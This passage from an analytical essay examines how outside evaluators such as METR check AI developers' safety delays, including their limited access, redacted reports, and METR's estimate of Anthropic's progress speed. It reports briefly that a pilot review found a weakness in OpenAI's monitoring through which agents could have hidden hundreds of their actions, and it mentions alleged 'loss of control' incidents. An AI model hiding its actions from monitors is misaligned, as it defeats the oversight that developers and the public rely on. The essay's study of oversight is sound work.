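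Some outside reviewers working with Anthropic have fewer rights than METR. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. In October, the consultancy Accenture's work with Anthropic was still at an early stage, and its access was more limited. Yet CyberScoop reported on 30 November that METR, SecureBio and Accenture all had "employee-like access". Anthropic may have extended the access after October, or the article may have treated different levels of access as the same.

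OpenAI has fallen short of what Altman promised. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed. The assessment will focus on misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests and can't publish results about models that exist only inside the company. Goodfire will use its interpretability tools mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

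Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. thezvi welcomes the assessments but objects that none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

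That omission matters for judging a delay. If a company says that 100 people moved to safety work, an evaluator could check the claim quickly by reading their messages, new assignments and code changes. METR's terms at Anthropic seem broad enough to allow this, since they cover the company's practices. For example, METR could find out how many of the 18,000 security repairs came after the original November date for pretraining, but the published terms don't require it to.

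The evaluators are also not fully independent, because the companies choose them. Anthropic requires its evaluators to be financially independent of it. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also separates METR's embedded team from METR researchers who work with the company on other projects. The separation protects confidential information but makes it harder for the team to ask colleagues for a second opinion.

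A smaller trial at OpenAI shows how much outside researchers can find when a company gives them access. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring system from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

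OpenAI received a 61-page report from the trial, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. But they noted that the company was expanding its monitoring while they were there. This is a rare case of outsiders confirming some of a developer's work around the time of a delay.

### METR's review of Anthropic's pace

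METR's most detailed published study of a developer from the inside examines how fast Anthropic is improving its models. The study is separate from the work of METR's embedded team and began before that team was in place. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study took about two and a half full-time people from 12 August to 29 October, or roughly 28 person-weeks. The researchers held about 15 interviews and studied test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company.

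METR used Anthropic's version of Epoch's Capabilities Index to compare how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It estimated that they rose 1.9 times as fast after that date (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8). At that rate, Anthropic makes almost 23 months of its earlier progress in a year.

The estimate depends a lot on how the data is analysed, and other reasonable methods gave multiples from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4, or about 17 months of progress at the earlier pace in one year. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less specialised for benchmarks than other developers' models. Infobae raises the possibility that progress between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like an acceleration. METR's staff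 also disagreed about some points, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

The public can't settle these questions because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Zvi reports that METR submitted about 100 pages and that Anthropic had the right to redact anything. METR could disclose only what access it had, that there were redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. In KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, McCandlish says that details of what drives the acceleration are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some of the evidence secret, but it means readers have to trust METR's judgement because they can't check it.

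METR based its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report partly on a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares that version with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic put the acceleration of research at less than a factor of two. In the private one, the company's central estimate was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was not exactly false, but "about two" would have been more informative.

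Anthropic could likewise describe a delay in a way that is technically accurate but misleading. Access to the private record helps evaluators notice this and lets them test a company's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) used non-public material to review a section of Anthropic's February risk report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk.

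METR's November review ended a month before Anthropic announced the latest pretraining delay, so it could not assess that delay. It also measured how capable the models were, not how much safety work staff had done. But Zvi's list of the data includes staff numbers, records of who contributed to progress, and counts of code changes. With similar records on safety work, a small team could probably check a six-week delay in much less time than METR spent on this review.

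### Records that companies must hand over

These reviews depend on the companies' cooperation. Amodei has proposed a law that would make some of that cooperation compulsory. According to WPXI, it would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, as well as embedded evaluators who can independently assess a company's safety practices. To let outsiders check how a delay was used, such a law would have to require more than a risk assessment, which describes the dangers that remain but need not explain what staff did during the delay.

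Courts and legislatures can also demand internal records. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and its attorney general alleged that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case could reveal how OpenAI used its pauses. Zvi has endorsed a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks Congress should ask for METR's complete report. But a lawsuit can take years, so such evidence is more likely to correct later accounts of a delay than to help anyone judge it at the time.

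### What is public about each delay

The table shows how much outsiders know about each case. "Dates" are when the developer started and stopped holding something back, to within about a month. "Work" is what staff did in that time, and "results" are how much that work changed. "Outside confirmation" means someone other than the developer has confirmed its account. "Partly" means the information is incomplete.

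| Delay or long interval | Dates | Work | Results | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| GPT-4 with vision, 2022–23 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| First Claude, 2022–23 | Partly | No | No | No |
| gpt-oss, 2025 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
| Mythos-class models, spring 2026 | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
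| Anthropic's training environments, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Anthropic's summer pauses, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| OpenAI's training, September 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, autumn 2026 | Partly | No | No | No |
| Anthropic's next pretraining, November 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | No |
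| Anthropic's pause in general release, 2026 | No | Partly | No | No |
| Anthropic's limit on internal deployment, 2026 | No | Partly | No | No |

There is no "Yes" in either of the last two columns. To make the next delay easier to judge, a developer would need to publish only a few facts:

- the original date, which it should record with an outsider before anyone decides on a delay
- how many people changed jobs because of the delay, what they had been doing before, and for how long they moved
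- how many serious faults staff knew about on the original date, and how many they had repaired by the end
- results of the same tests on the system as it was on the original date and at the end, with the number of attempts
- which of these facts an outsider has checked, and what the developer removed from the outsider's report

A rival would not learn how to train a better model from any of this. A detailed list of faults could help attackers, but the developer could publish only the numbers and show the list to an embedded evaluator.

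Anthropic could still do most of this for its current delay, though it has no new model to save and test. It could hire the same kind of attackers in November and January and report how often they reached the computers that will hold the weights. It could also repeat its April review of the training environments, in which staff flagged more than 10% of them, and publish the new percentage before pretraining begins.
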